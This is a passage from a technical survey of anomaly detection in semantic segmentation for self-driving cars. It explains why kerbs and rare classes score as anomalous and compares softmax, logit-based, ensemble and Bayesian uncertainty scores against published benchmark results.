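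Researchers train many newer systems on street scenes with COCO objects pasted in as anomalies. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) argue in *LARAD* that this teaches a network to react to unusual textures, so it can miss ordinary objects in the wrong place, such as a traffic cone or a rubbish bin in the driving lane. They created more than 6,000 additional training images by moving background objects from Cityscapes onto the road.

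Adding these images raised the AP on RoadAnomaly from 92.1% to 94.1%. With only the images containing pasted COCO objects, the AP was already 89.4%, so training on unusual textures is enough to score well on this dataset. But RoadAnomaly mostly shows unusual objects, so it is a poor test of whether the system would notice a misplaced rubbish bin.

The same system still uses the maximum softmax score, as a map to direct a later part of the network to particular image regions. When Mu and colleagues replaced this map with a constant, the AP fell only from 94.1% to 93.3%. On the hidden test images of SegmentMeIfYouCan, the full system reached an AP of 96.6% for anomalies and 90.6% for obstacles.

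## Why do object edges and rare classes look more anomalous than the anomalies?

An anomaly score is only useful if it ranks the anomaly above everything else in the picture. A detector can therefore miss a dog because the network is too confident about the dog, or because it is even less confident about thousands of ordinary pixels. These ordinary pixels often lie on the border between two known classes or belong to known classes that the network usually predicts with low confidence.

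### Why a kerb scores high

From the road to the sidewalk, the logit for "road" falls and the logit for "sidewalk" rises. At the kerb the two are about equal, and softmax gives each class about half of the probability. The network has strong evidence that the pixel shows one of two familiar classes, but its softmax confidence is as low as it can be for an unfamiliar object. The same thing can happen along the outline of every car, pole and pedestrian, in every frame.

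The table uses invented logits to show the effect. The other 17 classes all have a logit of 0.

| Pixel | Road logit | Sidewalk logit | One minus maximum probability | Softmax entropy | Largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the road | 10 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 10 |
| Kerb | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 10 |
| Dog, labelled "road" | 6 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 6 |

Both softmax scores rank the kerb above the dog. Entropy narrows the gap because the dog's remaining probability is spread over many classes, while the kerb's is split between two.

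Object edges look anomalous partly because a network classifies each pixel from an area of the image around it, called the receptive field. *Uncertainty Aware Proposal Segmentation for Unknown Object Detection* (2021) attributes the high uncertainty of border pixels to receptive fields that contain features of both the object and the background.

A high score at a kerb is reasonable if the score is meant to detect wrong labels, because segmentation networks make many of their mistakes at borders. When Blum and colleagues used maximum softmax probability to find pixels the network had misclassified, instead of anomalies, it reached an average precision of 67.4%, compared with the 38.9% that random scores would get.

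Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a classifier with a single number as its input to show how entropy can be higher on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones. The two classes follow bell curves centred on −0.4 and 0.4, each with a standard deviation of 1. At 0 the classes are equally likely, so a standard classifier's entropy is highest there, although this is where the training data is most plentiful. At 6, where there is practically no training data, the exact formula gives one class a probability of 99%, so entropy is close to zero. A kerb is like the input at 0, because the network has trained on thousands of kerbs and still cannot determine exactly where the road ends.

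### How much harm edges can do

*Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (Angus, Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) reports that class borders get high anomaly scores in all its example score maps, including those for mutual information. The maps don't show how much the borders affect detection, but a rough calculation can help estimate it.

The 2048 by 1024 frame used earlier has about 4,800 anomalous pixels and 1.7 million normal ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the normal pixels lie at edges and that half of these score higher than every pixel of the object. Then 42,500 false pixels rank above the first correct one. Even if all the other normal pixels scored lower than the object, precision could not exceed 4,800 out of 47,300, or about 10%. AP would be about 5%, because precision is lower still at thresholds that detect only part of the object. Chan and colleagues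 measured an AP of 5.6% for softmax on the images this frame is based on, so a small share of badly ranked edge pixels could in principle produce a result that poor.

But the same 42,500 pixels would give an FPR95 of only 2.5%, and the measured value was 40.5%. That is about 689,000 false-positive pixels, eight times as many as all the edge pixels in the example. If edges alone produced them, in strips 16 pixels wide along each class border, the borders would have a total length of about 43,000 pixels, or 21 times the width of the frame. That seems too long for most street scenes, so edges can explain a low AP much more easily than a high FPR95.

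Angus and colleagues tried to remove the borders directly by filtering the score maps with standard image-processing steps, such as shrinking and growing bright regions. This generally improved the results, but only by about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This is only weak evidence that edges cause little of the problem, because of the images used in the test. One of the two main sets had about three normal pixels for every anomalous one, compared with about 350 in the example frame. Even if 2.5% of the normal pixels in that set outranked every anomaly, precision could still reach 93%, so removing them would improve it little. In the other set, the team scored only cars and auto-rickshaws, which leaves out most of the borders in a street.

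RoadObstacle21 excludes the outlines of buildings, trees and parked cars from scoring, but softmax still wrongly flagged 57 pixels for every one it flagged correctly at 95% recall. Class borders probably don't explain most of these false alarms, since the road surface has few such borders. Angus and colleagues also noticed high anomaly scores in shadows and far down the road. They suggest that such features would hardly affect the classification of a whole image but disrupt the scores of single pixels.

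### The maximum logit

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed a simple alternative to softmax. They use the largest logit itself, with a minus sign so that a low logit gives a high anomaly score:

$$s = -\max_c z_c$$

One argument for using the largest logit instead of the top softmax probability comes from image classifiers with hundreds of classes, many of which look alike. If a photograph shows a dog that could belong to either of two similar breeds, softmax splits the probability between them. The top probability is then low even though the dog is familiar, so the softmax score wrongly marks the photograph as unfamiliar. The largest logit can stay high even when a second class has a logit just as high.

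Their results fit this explanation. Replacing softmax with the maximum logit raised the area under the ROC curve by 0.14 points on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and by about ten points on Places365, which has 365 scene types.

Cityscapes has only 19 classes, so this problem should be smaller there, but it doesn't disappear. If the network gives a truck a logit of 10 for both "truck" and "bus", the truck gets the same scores as the kerb in the table, in its interior as well as along its edges.

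The maximum logit may also help at the edges themselves. In the table, it ranks the dog as more anomalous than the kerb, because the dog's largest logit is 6 and the kerb's is 10. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a possible "hand-off" at edges, in which one class's logit rises as the other's falls, so the largest stays about the same. They found that the maximum logit still gave high anomaly scores at class borders, but less often than softmax did. The hand-off may not always be so smooth. If both logits fell to 5 at the kerb, the maximum logit would rank the kerb as more anomalous than the dog too.

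A score that avoids false alarms at object edges can still be poor at detecting anomalies. The same team tested an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input image, and used the difference between the image and its copy as the score. This score can avoid the border problem because it does not depend on class probabilities, but its AP on the synthetic street scenes of StreetHazards was 2.2%, compared with 6.6% for softmax and 10.6% for the maximum logit.

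### Each class has its own range of logits

A maximum logit of 6 still counts as equally suspicious whether the network has labelled the pixel "road" or "train". Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021) found in *Standardized Max Logits* that the typical size of the largest logit differs greatly between predicted classes. An unknown object that the network labels "road" can have a higher maximum logit than a real train, so the train looks more anomalous. With a single threshold for all classes, catching the object then means flagging many real trains.

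Their solution is to compare each pixel only with other pixels that got the same label. They run the network on its training images and calculate the mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of the maximum logit over all pixels that it labels as class $c$. For a new pixel with maximum logit $L$ and predicted class $\hat y$, the standardised max logit is

$$S = \frac{L - \mu_{\hat y}}{\sigma_{\hat y}}$$

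and the anomaly score is $-S$. This requires no retraining and no examples of unusual objects.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that pixels labelled "road" have a mean maximum logit of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and pixels labelled "train" have a mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 2. A dog labelled "road" with a maximum logit of 6 gets $S = -4$, four standard deviations below the mean for road. A real train with a maximum logit of 5 gets $S = 0$, which is typical for train. The plain maximum logit would rank the train as more anomalous than the dog.

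Hendrycks and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern in softmax outputs. Image classifiers predict some classes with consistently high confidence and others with low confidence, and the way they divide the remaining probability also depends on the class. In an appendix, the researchers average the softmax outputs of all validation images with the same predicted class to get a template for that class. The anomaly score is the distance from a new image's output to the nearest template, so an image counts as normal if its output is typical for its class. This score worked about as well as the maximum logit on large image collections, but they preferred the maximum logit for its convenience.

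A likely reason the ranges differ is that some classes have far more training pixels than others. Road and sky fill much of every street scene, while bicycles and trains cover few pixels, so the network has much less data for learning to recognise them. Hölle and colleagues argue that detectors trained to be uncertain about stand-in objects also confuse rare known classes with unknown ones, because the network is uncertain about both. They add that a single class can contain very different things, such as the windscreen, door and tyre of a car.

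Their own detector therefore doesn't use the segmentation network's uncertainty. It takes image features from DINOv2, the pre-trained foundation model, and trains a small classifier to tell Cityscapes pixels from pasted COCO objects. The classifier also estimates how much evidence it has for its answer. Compared with a standard classifier trained on the same features and images, this lowered the average FPR95 over five datasets from 4.4% to 2.5%. The team credits better handling of both rare classes and imperfect stand-ins, but the comparison doesn't separate the two. (The detector also only partly marks tyres, because tyres appear on cars in Cityscapes. This is bad news for finding a lost one.)

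### Separating the class effect from the edges

Jung and colleagues also clean up the edges in two steps after standardisation. They tested the steps separately, so their results give some idea of how much of the failure comes from edges.

The first step, iterative boundary suppression, spreads values from the interior of each region towards its border. It treats every pixel within 8 pixels of a change in predicted class as a border pixel, and replaces its value with the average of the non-border pixels in the 3 by 3 square around it. It repeats this for three more rounds, reducing the distance by 2 pixels each time.

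The second step, dilated smoothing, replaces each pixel's value with a weighted average of its surroundings to remove isolated outliers. The filter uses a 7 by 7 grid of pixels spaced six apart, so it covers a square 37 pixels wide.

The table shows results on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images. All rows use the same network, DeepLabv3+ with a ResNet101 backbone. The two rows that combine plain scores with the edge steps come from the changes the team reports.

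| Score | AP (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 6.0 | 45.6 |
| Maximum softmax probability, suppression and smoothing | 7.1 | 48.9 |
| Softmax entropy | 13.9 | 44.9 |
| Maximum logit | 18.8 | 38.1 |
| Maximum logit, suppression and smoothing | 17.3 | 40.7 |
| Standardised max logit | 27.6 | 15.5 |
| Standardised, suppression only | 31.6 | 14.6 |
| Standardised, smoothing only | 36.0 | 15.7 |
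| Standardised, suppression and smoothing | 36.6 | 14.5 |

Standardisation reduced false alarms the most, lowering FPR95 by 22.7 of the 31.1 points between plain softmax and the full method. Boundary suppression lowered it by about one further point. Standardisation also raised AP by 8.8 points. Boundary suppression raised AP by 4.0 points on its own, but by only 0.6 points when smoothing was already in place, so boundary suppression and smoothing seem to remove many of the same errors.

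The most direct test of whether edges ruin the softmax score is to apply the edge steps to it. Doing so raised AP by only 1.1 points and worsened FPR95. The team attributes the poor result to softmax being so overconfident about the anomalies that their scores resemble those of normal pixels, so cleaning up the neighbourhood can't separate them. Averaging plain maximum logits causes trouble because the same value means different things in different classes.

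The suppression step is imperfect, so these figures could understate the effect of edges. If the network labels a small object differently from the road around it, the object has its own borders, and an object narrower than about 16 pixels has no interior to copy values from. The step may then overwrite the object with values from the road. Jung and colleagues warn that smoothing might also remove very small obstacles.

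Part of the improvement from softmax to the maximum logit may also come from better scores at edges, through the hand-off. If edges explained all of that improvement and everything the two cleaning steps added, they would account for about 70% of the gain in AP but only about a quarter of the reduction in FPR95. The true shares are probably lower, since the maximum logit also helps with similar classes and smoothing removes errors away from edges. Edges thus seem to matter for AP, but most false alarms at high recall come from elsewhere.

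Another test by the same team supports this. They applied the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous pixels to ordinary Cityscapes images, counting every flagged pixel as a segmentation error. The network's mIoU fell from 80.3% to 19.2% with maximum softmax probability, 26.2% with the maximum logit and 68.7% with their full method. Losing only the outlines would ruin thin classes such as poles but leave most of the road, sky and buildings intact, so an mIoU of 19.2% means that softmax also flagged large parts of the interiors.

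### How well standardisation works elsewhere

On the hidden test images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, the full method had an AP of 31.05% and an FPR95 of 21.5%. The leaderboard lists 1.77% and 44.9% for maximum softmax probability, but on a different backbone, Xception, although the two networks have almost the same mIoU (80.3%). On the validation images, softmax had an AP of 6.0% with the team's own network, so the sixfold increase in the table is a fairer measure of the improvement than the seventeenfold increase on the leaderboard.

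The full method also helped three smaller backbones, raising their AP from between 2.6% and 4.1% with softmax to between 14.4% and 18.5%. Standardisation alone added less than a millisecond to a running time of about 61 milliseconds per image, and boundary suppression added 13 milliseconds.

An FPR95 of 14.5% means about 54 falsely flagged pixels for every correctly flagged one on the validation images. Results vary a lot between datasets. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists these figures for the two main tracks of SegmentMeIfYouCan.

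| Score (AP / FPR95, in %) | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 28.0 / 72.0 | 15.7 / 16.6 |
| Standardised max logits | 46.8 / 39.5 | 3.4 / 36.8 |

Standardised max logits did much better than softmax on whole street scenes but much worse on the road surface. The softmax figures come from the WideResNet38 network with extra training on Mapillary, so differences between the networks may explain some of this. The method may also contribute. Most of the scored pixels in RoadObstacle21 are road, so aligning the ranges of different classes can't help much. And the mean and standard deviation for road come from Cityscapes asphalt, so if the logits drop on gravel, snow or wet road, standardisation would make the whole surface look unusual for its class.

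### Edges in newer detectors

Many newer detectors avoid the competition between classes at borders by predicting whole regions, called masks, and then giving each mask a class. *RbA* (2022), short for "rejected by all", treats these predictions as a separate yes-or-no classifier for each known class. A pixel is anomalous only if all the classifiers reject it. A kerb pixel therefore counts as normal if either the road or the sidewalk classifier accepts it, and the paper reports considerably fewer false positives at borders between known classes and in ambiguous background. *Maskomaly* (2023) gives a separate fixed score to areas where the masks of two known classes overlap.

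*Mask2Anomaly* (2023) names false positives, particularly around object boundaries, as one of the main problems in the field. It criticizes boundary suppression and smoothing because they need tuning for each dataset. It instead sets the anomaly score to zero in all background regions except the road. This removes many borders from the anomaly map, along with entire hedges and walls, but it would also hide an animal that the network mistakes for part of a hedge.

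*Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares score maps from several detectors and finds that RPL, which was trained with pasted objects, still produces many false positives along object boundaries and off the road. Its evidence on edges is visual, like that of the earlier papers. Counting false positives by distance from the nearest class border would show how much edges matter, and the step-by-step results of Jung and colleagues are only a substitute for that count.

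False alarms can also cover whole regions. Work by He and colleagues shows high scores on ordinary sky and trees, where clouds or unusual colours look different from the training images. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *OoDDINO* that scores vary so much within an image that no single threshold works. In their example, a threshold low enough to capture the whole anomaly also captures large areas of background, and raising it to remove the background also removes parts of the anomaly. They use an object detector to find suspicious areas and set different thresholds inside and outside them. Standardisation by class also judges each pixel against an appropriate comparison group.

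Varghese and colleagues had to deal with both kinds of false alarm in September 2026, even though their scores come from a foundation model. Their predicted road area tends to stop a few pixels short of kerbs and guardrails, so they widen it by ten pixels. A larger margin would remove more false alarms at the border but could also cover small obstacles next to the kerb. They also filter out the camera car's bonnet, which consistently gets a high score because it looks nothing like the road.

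## Why do dropout and ensembles add so little?

Dropout and ensembles produce several predictions for each pixel, in the hope that they will differ on an object that no network has learned. On street scenes, these methods improved detection only slightly and sometimes made it worse. In the fairest comparison, by Galesso and colleagues, a deep ensemble added at most 2.3 points of average precision (AP) over a single network. The gains are small partly because of what mutual information measures and partly because the members of an ensemble are so similar.

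### What disagreement rewards

For example, suppose an ensemble has two members and two classes, road and sidewalk. A cardboard box lies in the road, and the members label it "road" with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.96. The averaged prediction, 0.97, has an entropy of 0.135 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The two separate predictions have entropies of 0.098 and 0.168, which average 0.133. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.002 nats.

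Suppose the members give "road" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 at a kerb. The average probability is 0.6, which has an entropy of 0.673 nats. The members' own entropies are 0.325 and 0.611, which average 0.468. The mutual information is the difference, 0.205 nats, more than a hundred times the value for the box.

| Pixel | Members' probabilities for "road" | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
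|---|---|---|---|
| Box, labelled "road" | 0.98 and 0.96 | 0.135 | 0.002 |
| Kerb, members agree | 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.673 | 0 |
| Kerb, members disagree | 0.90 and 0.30 | 0.673 | 0.205 |

Mutual information is low at a kerb only when the ensemble members agree about it. Two networks can place the same kerb a pixel or two apart and so disagree about the pixels in between. This probably explains why Angus and colleagues saw high values at class borders in their maps of mutual information too.

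Adding members would help detect the box only if some of them gave it a clearly different answer. With two classes, if every member gives "road" a probability of at least 96%, mutual information cannot exceed about 0.015 nats, however many members there are.

### Why the members agree about the box

The members of an ensemble share their training images, architecture and training objective. The objective rewards them for telling road from sidewalk, but not for recognizing that a box isn't road. If the features one member uses to tell road from sidewalk make a box look like road, the other members' features probably do too. Many segmentation networks also start from the same pre-trained weights, which makes their features more similar.

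Dropout samples have even more in common than ensemble members, since each pass uses the same trained network with some units switched off. Dropout also trains the network to give the right label whichever units are off, which pushes the passes towards the same answer.

In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many uncertainty methods on image classifiers and found that ensemble members agree on the most likely class for most images, familiar or not.

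Gillis and Spadon (2026) varied ensemble diversity directly in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*. They attached 32 output heads to one trained network and kept its features fixed. The heads tended to converge towards the same function, so Gillis and Spadon added a penalty for similar weights. On a wide residual network trained on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the penalty raised a measure of weight diversity from 0.04 to 0.97, where 1 is the maximum. The area under the ROC curve for separating the trained classes from other images rose only from 74.6% to 77.1% when those images came from the five held-out classes, and from 84.5% to 86.9% when they showed house numbers.

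On a smaller network, the penalty increased weight diversity just as much, but detection of house numbers fell from 69.7% to 68.5%. Switching to the wide network raised the results by 10 and 15 points, even without the penalty. Better features helped much more than more varied heads.

Heads with different weights can still make the same predictions, so Gillis and Spadon also penalized similar activations. On the small network, this raised the variance of the predictions on familiar images from 0.05 to 9.3 thousandths, compared with 22.1 for a deep ensemble. On two stronger networks, it raised the area under the ROC curve by 2.0 and 2.4 points over the weight penalty for images clearly different from the training data. For images similar to the training data, it added 1.5 points on one network and almost nothing on the other. Diversity therefore helps, but a very large increase in diversity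 goes with a gain of a few points.

### The strongest case for Bayesian methods

Dropout and small ensembles are crude approximations to Bayesian inference, so their poor results might be weak evidence of how well exact inference would work. Hein and colleagues proved that an ordinary ReLU network becomes almost fully confident on inputs far enough from its training data. The best argument for the Bayesian approach is a proof that it fixes this fault. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) shows that in a network with two classes, uncertainty about the last layer's weights alone is enough to prevent this overconfidence.

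Their method keeps the trained features $h$ and replaces the fixed last-layer weights with a Gaussian distribution, which has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The ordinary network has the logit $\mu \cdot h$. Averaging the predictions over the Gaussian gives, to a good approximation, the probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$ with

$$z = \frac{\mu \cdot h}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\, h^{\top}\Sigma h}}$$

The term $h^{\top}\Sigma h$ is the variance of the logit, which is large when the training data leaves the weights for these features uncertain. Without the correction, a logit of 5 gives a confidence of 99.3%. The corrected confidence is 99.0% if the variance is 0.5, but drops to 75% if the variance is 50.

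For the proof, Kristiadi and colleagues multiply an input by an ever larger number. Eventually the features grow in proportion to that number, and so does the numerator. But the square root in the denominator grows at the same rate, so the ratio levels off instead of growing without limit. In the limit,

$$|z| \le \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest variance that the Gaussian has in any direction. Confidence therefore stays below a fixed ceiling even infinitely far away.

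The method also needs no retraining and, with two classes, leaves every predicted label unchanged. It increased the time to classify the CIFAR-10 test images from 1.2 to 1.7 seconds.

Bayesian networks also have an advantage when training data is scarce. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained ordinary and Bayesian networks on 5,000 handwritten digits and tested them on pictures of clothing. The ordinary network's softmax entropy had an area under the ROC curve of 79.3%, while the Bayesian network's mutual information reached 93.8% and its predictive entropy 94.2%. The two networks classified digits almost equally well, so accuracy doesn't explain the gap.

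### Testing the guarantee

The guarantee applies to inputs far from the training data, and an unexpected object on a road is not far in that sense. Kristiadi and colleagues tested both kinds of input. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for the ordinary network and for the same network with a Gaussian over its last layer.

| Trained on | Noise images multiplied by 2,000 (%) | Real images from another dataset (%) |
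|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.9 → 100.0 | House numbers: 95.8 → 96.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.8 → 99.9 | House numbers: 78.8 → 80.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 → 9.6 | Letters: 89.2 → 92.0 |

The correction worked almost perfectly on multiplied noise for the two networks trained on photographs, but no camera could produce such input. On real images, the gain was 0.6 to 2.8 points. The digit classifier remained overconfident even on the noise. The theorem covers only two classes, and this classifier has ten. A Gaussian over all of its layers fixed the problem, raising its result on the noise to 97.3%.

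On the CIFAR-10 network, the correction lowered the average confidence on house numbers from 62.5% to 45.9%. But the ordinary network was already less confident on most of those images than on the familiar ones, so the ranking hardly changed, and therefore neither did detection.

The formula also shows why the proof offers little protection against a lost tyre. The inequality above holds for every input, so the ceiling on confidence can never be lower than the network's confidence on ordinary road. If the network classifies asphalt with 99% confidence, the proof allows 99% confidence on a tyre too. A large variance $h^{\top}\Sigma h$ could lower the confidence on the tyre. But if the tyre has much the same features as asphalt, that variance is small, because millions of road pixels have tightly constrained the weights for those features.

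### Would exact Bayesian inference do better?

D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that even exact Bayesian inference need not give unfamiliar inputs high uncertainty. A more exact method than a Gaussian over one layer might still give more useful uncertainty.

Suppose a model can choose between only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which give different answers everywhere, and $g$ generated the training data. A few observations are enough to rule out $h$. The model is then certain that $g$ is right, and it is as certain far from the data as near it. Even though the inference is perfect, the model's uncertainty cannot show whether an input is unusual.

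Whether a model stays uncertain far from its training data therefore depends on which functions were plausible before training, known as the prior over functions. In a neural network, the architecture and the distribution of the weights before training determine this prior, and few engineers choose either with unknown objects in mind.

Gaussian processes, a type of model that allows exact inference, let D'Angelo and Henning compare priors. In one common version, how strongly the values at two points depend on each other is determined only by the distance between the points. The uncertainty at a new input $x_*$ is then

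$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - \sum_i \beta_i(x_*)\, k(x_*, x_i)$$

where $k$ measures the similarity of two inputs, the $x_i$ are the training inputs and the $\beta_i$ are weights that depend on the data. The first term is the same everywhere, and the second is large only near training data. Uncertainty therefore starts high everywhere and falls only where there are observations, just as an anomaly detector needs.

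An infinitely wide ReLU network with random weights also behaves as a Gaussian process, but with a different $k$. Its first term varies from place to place, and the similarity between two inputs does not follow their distance. On a simple two-dimensional dataset, this network's exact uncertainty matched the location of the data less well. Finite networks, sampled with a slow but accurate method, gave similar patterns. When the training data were pairs of handwritten digits, some test digits had much higher uncertainty than some pictures of clothing.

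The team also found that a prior that helps prediction can harm detection. On data with a repeating pattern, a model whose prior favours repeating functions had about half the test error of one with a distance-based prior (0.014 against 0.029, with a wide spread between runs). But it was also certain far outside the data, because its prior implies that the pattern continues. A similar conflict could arise on the road, where an engineer wants a network to extend what it has learned about asphalt to a gravel track.

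Most of these experiments are small regression problems, so they don't prove that the prior caused the benchmark failures. But they remove the common defence that the approximation is to blame and a better one would find an unexpected object such as a dog. The distance-based prior isn't a ready solution, because D'Angelo and Henning expect its link to data density to weaken badly for high-dimensional inputs such as images.

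### Larger networks can disagree less

Disagreement among predictions also tends to shrink as networks grow. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse and demonstrates it first with ensembles whose members are ensembles.

If two networks give a pixel a 99% probability of "road" and two others give it 1%, the mutual information across the four is 0.64 nats. Now combine them into two pairs, each with one network of either kind. Both pairs average to 50%, so the mutual information across the pairs is zero. The disagreement within each pair now counts as part of that pair's own entropy. Predictive entropy is still 0.69 nats because the overall average has not changed.

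Kirsch trained 24 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and grouped them in this way, from 24 single networks up to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, mutual information on images of house numbers fell and detection slowly got worse. Kirsch describes the loss in detection as modest, but large enough to separate the best methods from baselines such as softmax entropy.

Kirsch suggests that a single wide network may average over many smaller networks within it, so that separately trained wide networks end up alike. In ensembles of ten digit classifiers, mutual information fell as he widened the networks, while accuracy stayed about the same. Detection of clothing pictures still improved slightly, since lower mutual information everywhere does no harm if the inputs keep the same ranking. Kirsch notes that an earlier study of similar networks found a significant loss of detection on CIFAR-10.

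Kirsch also recovered much of the lost disagreement by extracting ten sub-networks from one wide network, but their predictive entropy detected clothing less well than the original network's softmax entropy. He presents internal averaging as a hypothesis that fits these results, and other explanations remain possible. If the hypothesis holds for segmentation networks, a stronger backbone might give better features but less disagreement for mutual information to measure.

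### Measuring disagreement before softmax

Two members can give almost the same probability while their logits differ a lot, because softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Raina (2025), in *Logit Disagreement*, therefore compares the logits directly. For each of $T$ samples, the method takes the logit $z^{(t)}$ of the class that the average prediction favours, and replaces negative values with a tiny positive number. The score is

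$$D = \frac{\big(\sum_t z^{(t)}\big)^2}{\sum_t \big(z^{(t)}\big)^2}$$

It equals $T$ when all the logits are equal and approaches 1 when one logit is much larger than the rest, so a low value marks an unfamiliar input.

The new score can reverse the ranking in the first table if the logits are suitable. Suppose the members give the box "road" logits of 12 and 5, and the other logits are 8.1 and 1.8. Their "road" probabilities are still 0.98 and 0.96, but $D$ is 1.71 out of a possible 2. At the kerb, "road" logits of 11 and 10 with sidewalk logits of 8.8 and 10.8 still give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and $D$ is 1.995. The box has the lower $D$, so it now looks more anomalous than the kerb. I chose these logits to produce the reversal, though, and nothing in training forces the members to have different logits for a box.

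Raina tested the score on whole images with Bayesian networks, drawing 500 samples of the weights for each. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results. The second figure in each cell is the share of unfamiliar images that the score misses when it wrongly flags 5% of the familiar ones.

| Unfamiliar images (area under the ROC curve / share missed, in %) | Mutual information | Predictive entropy | Logit disagreement |
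|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 94.8 / 33.6 | 96.7 / 21.6 | 96.8 / 16.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 89.8 / 53.5 | 90.3 / 50.7 | 89.8 / 44.4 |
| Scenes | 93.7 / 41.9 | 94.5 / 36.9 | 95.3 / 25.7 |
| Textures | 93.9 / 43.8 | 94.9 / 37.1 | 95.0 / 34.0 |

Logit disagreement misses far fewer images than mutual information does. Its advantage over predictive entropy is smaller, and when the familiar images were digits, predictive entropy did slightly better on three of four datasets. On CIFAR-10, Raina had to multiply the standard deviations of the last layer's weights by 100 to get enough variation between samples.

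The logits may account for much of the gain. In Raina and Schmah's experiments with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, mutual information over 500 Bayesian samples had an area under the ROC curve of only 60.8% against scenes. A single network reached 92.5% with softmax entropy and 93.3% with its maximum logit. Averaging the logits over the Bayesian samples before taking the maximum gave 95.1%.

Even the best case in the table would be a weak detector on the road. The Fishyscapes frame used earlier has about 350 normal pixels for every anomalous one. If the figures for house numbers carried over to that frame, flagging 5% of the normal pixels would give about 27 falsely flagged pixels for each correctly flagged one with mutual information, and about 21 with logit disagreement.

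### The image-level comparison of November 2026

Hofman and colleagues measured how much the common scores add on images with one main subject. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and adapted pre-trained ones to ImageNet, using ten members per ensemble and 100 passes for dropout. The first number in each cell is the area under the ROC curve for unfamiliar images that resemble the training data, and the second is for clearly different ones.

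| Method (area under the ROC curve, in %) | CIFAR-10: similar / different | ImageNet: similar / different |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 87.2 / 91.2 | 77.7 / 77.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.8 / 89.4 | 77.3 / 78.0 |
| Gaussian over the weights (Laplace approximation) | 86.8 / 90.1 | 78.5 / 82.1 |
| Ten heads on one shared network | 50.2 / 49.8 | 68.1 / 73.3 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.1 / 92.8 | 78.3 / 82.0 |
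| Same ensemble, score based on ranges | 91.8 / 95.2 | 80.0 / 82.8 |

Deep ensembles are the strongest of the standard methods, and Hofman and colleagues recommend them to anyone who needs one method for several tasks. They beat a single network by 0.6 to 4.1 points. Dropout does no better than a single network and sometimes does worse, by up to 3.4 points. On ImageNet, all the ensemble members started from the same pre-trained weights, and the ensembles' lead on similar images almost disappeared.

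Heads that share one network perform at chance level on CIFAR-10, as one would expect if they barely disagree. Too little disagreement could also explain why the ensemble in SegmentMeIfYouCan performs near chance.

The score in the last row reuses the ten networks of the deep ensemble. It takes the lowest and highest probability that any network gives each class, then measures how far the entropy could vary within those ranges. This adds 0.8 to 2.4 points without further training, so mutual information leaves some of the useful information in an ensemble unused.

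In another test, the team replaced mutual information with a measure that counts disagreement only when the members choose different labels. For the deep ensemble on CIFAR-10, the result on similar images fell from 90.1% to 79.9%. Most of the useful signal therefore lies in small differences between the members' probabilities, which are harder to pick out on a street because larger differences appear at every kerb.

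At best, the ensemble raised the area under the ROC curve from 87.2% to 90.1%. If the scores of normal and anomalous pixels followed bell curves of equal width, this would lower FPR95 from roughly 52% to 43%. In the Fishyscapes frame, the number of false pixels for each correct one would fall from about 190 to about 160. Galesso and colleagues measured a smaller gain on street scenes, where an ensemble lowered FPR95 by at most 2.5 points. The image tests also use equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar pictures, and they don't score the borders between objects, where ensemble members disagree most easily.

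## Is uncertainty about the model the same thing as novelty?

Ensembles and dropout give crude estimates of uncertainty about the model. A better estimate would help a car detect a lost tyre only if that uncertainty is high for unfamiliar objects. Some researchers think it is, and attribute the missed objects to poor estimates. Others think model uncertainty and novelty are separate quantities, so even a perfect measurement of model uncertainty could be a poor measure of novelty.

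### Three questions about a pixel

A score can measure doubt about which known label is right (label uncertainty), doubt about which of the models that fit the training data is right (model uncertainty), or how unlike the training data a pixel is (novelty). A pixel often scores high on one of these and low on another, as some made-up examples show.

| Pixel | Label uncertainty | Model uncertainty | Novelty | Anomaly in the benchmarks? |
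|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerb on which all networks agree | High | Low | Low | No |
| Train, a class with few training pixels | Varies | High | Low | No |
| Dog that every network labels "person" | Low | Low | High | Yes |
| Gravel that every network labels "road" | Low | Low | High | No |

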